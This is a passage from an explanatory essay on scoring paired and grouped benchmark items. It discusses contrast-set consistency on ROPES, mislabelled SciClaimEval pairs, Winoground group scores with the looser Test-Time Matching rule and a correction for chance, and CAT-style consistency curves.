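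Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. On ROPES, a set of questions about causes and effects, the people in the contrast-set study scored 76.0% on the originals and 73.0% on the edited versions. Depending on how their errors overlapped, they could have answered both questions correctly in anywhere from 49% to 73% of the pairs. The model's consistency of 17.6% is poor by comparison, but it clearly shouldn't be judged against 100%.

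Grouping also makes wrong labels easier to find, because a reviewer can compare a false claim with its true partner and see what changed. Bao and colleagues found several mislabelled pairs in SciClaimEval this way. In one, the only edit lowered a p-value, so the altered evidence still supported the claim. They reported the three clearest cases, and the organisers agreed to remove them.

Their broader conclusion, that most of the remaining errors were unavoidable, is less convincing. They argue that a model can't detect when someone has swapped two names in a chart's legend, because the new chart is still coherent. But the task doesn't require a model to detect the swap, and legend swaps may just be hard to read. A model that reads the legend correctly can reject the claim if the altered chart contradicts it, and if the chart doesn't contradict it, the label is wrong.

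### Partial ability

A model can fail a group even when it ranks the items correctly. When Bao and colleagues combined three models, the combination gave both items the same label in 27.3% of pairs. Changing the cut-off for "supported" raised pair accuracy by at most half a point. Comparing the two items' support scores instead corrected 80 of the 99 failed pairs. The models had usually ranked the two items correctly, but no single cut-off worked for every claim.

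Research on matching images with captions has raised a sharper version of this objection. Each group in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order. A model gives image i and caption j a similarity score sᵢⱼ, where s₁₁ and s₂₂ are the scores for the correct matches. The usual group score requires both s₁₁ and s₂₂ to exceed both s₁₂ and s₂₁. If the scores are random, the chance that the correct matches have the highest two of the four scores is 1/6.

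Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that this is too strict. They require only that

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁,

which means that the correct way of matching everything beats the alternative. Under this rule, GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, and that of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, rose from 10.25% to 67%.

Part of the increase comes from the easier rule, which also raises the chance level from 17% to 50%. After correction for chance, GPT-4.1 improves from about 0.64 to 0.83. SigLIP-B16 goes from slightly below chance to 0.34, so it had some ability that the strict rule didn't detect, but much less than its uncorrected 67% would imply. Zhu and colleagues also compare GPT-4.1's new score with a human estimate of 85.5%, but that estimate comes from the stricter rule, so the comparison doesn't show that the model outperformed people. Like the top systems in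 SciClaimEval, their method uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image.

*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) looked for the source of such failures. In about 60% of the groups where a caption did not score highest with its own image, the correct matching still had the higher total score, but one image had higher scores overall. A group score can't distinguish this problem from a failure to understand the captions, although the two need different remedies.

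The right score depends on how the model will be used. If people will give it one hypothesis at a time, the strict score is the better measure, because ranking two versions correctly isn't enough. A builder can still publish the four counts for each set of pairs, as in the table for the novels, so that readers can tell a model that accepts both versions from one that prefers the false version.

Larger groups need a different summary. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) tests models on several variations of the same multiple-choice question and plots how accuracy falls as the required consistency rises. For contrast sets, a similar curve could show the share of groups in which a model gets at least one item right, at least two, and so on up to all. If a model often gets four out of five right, the builder can check whether it keeps missing the same kind of negative.
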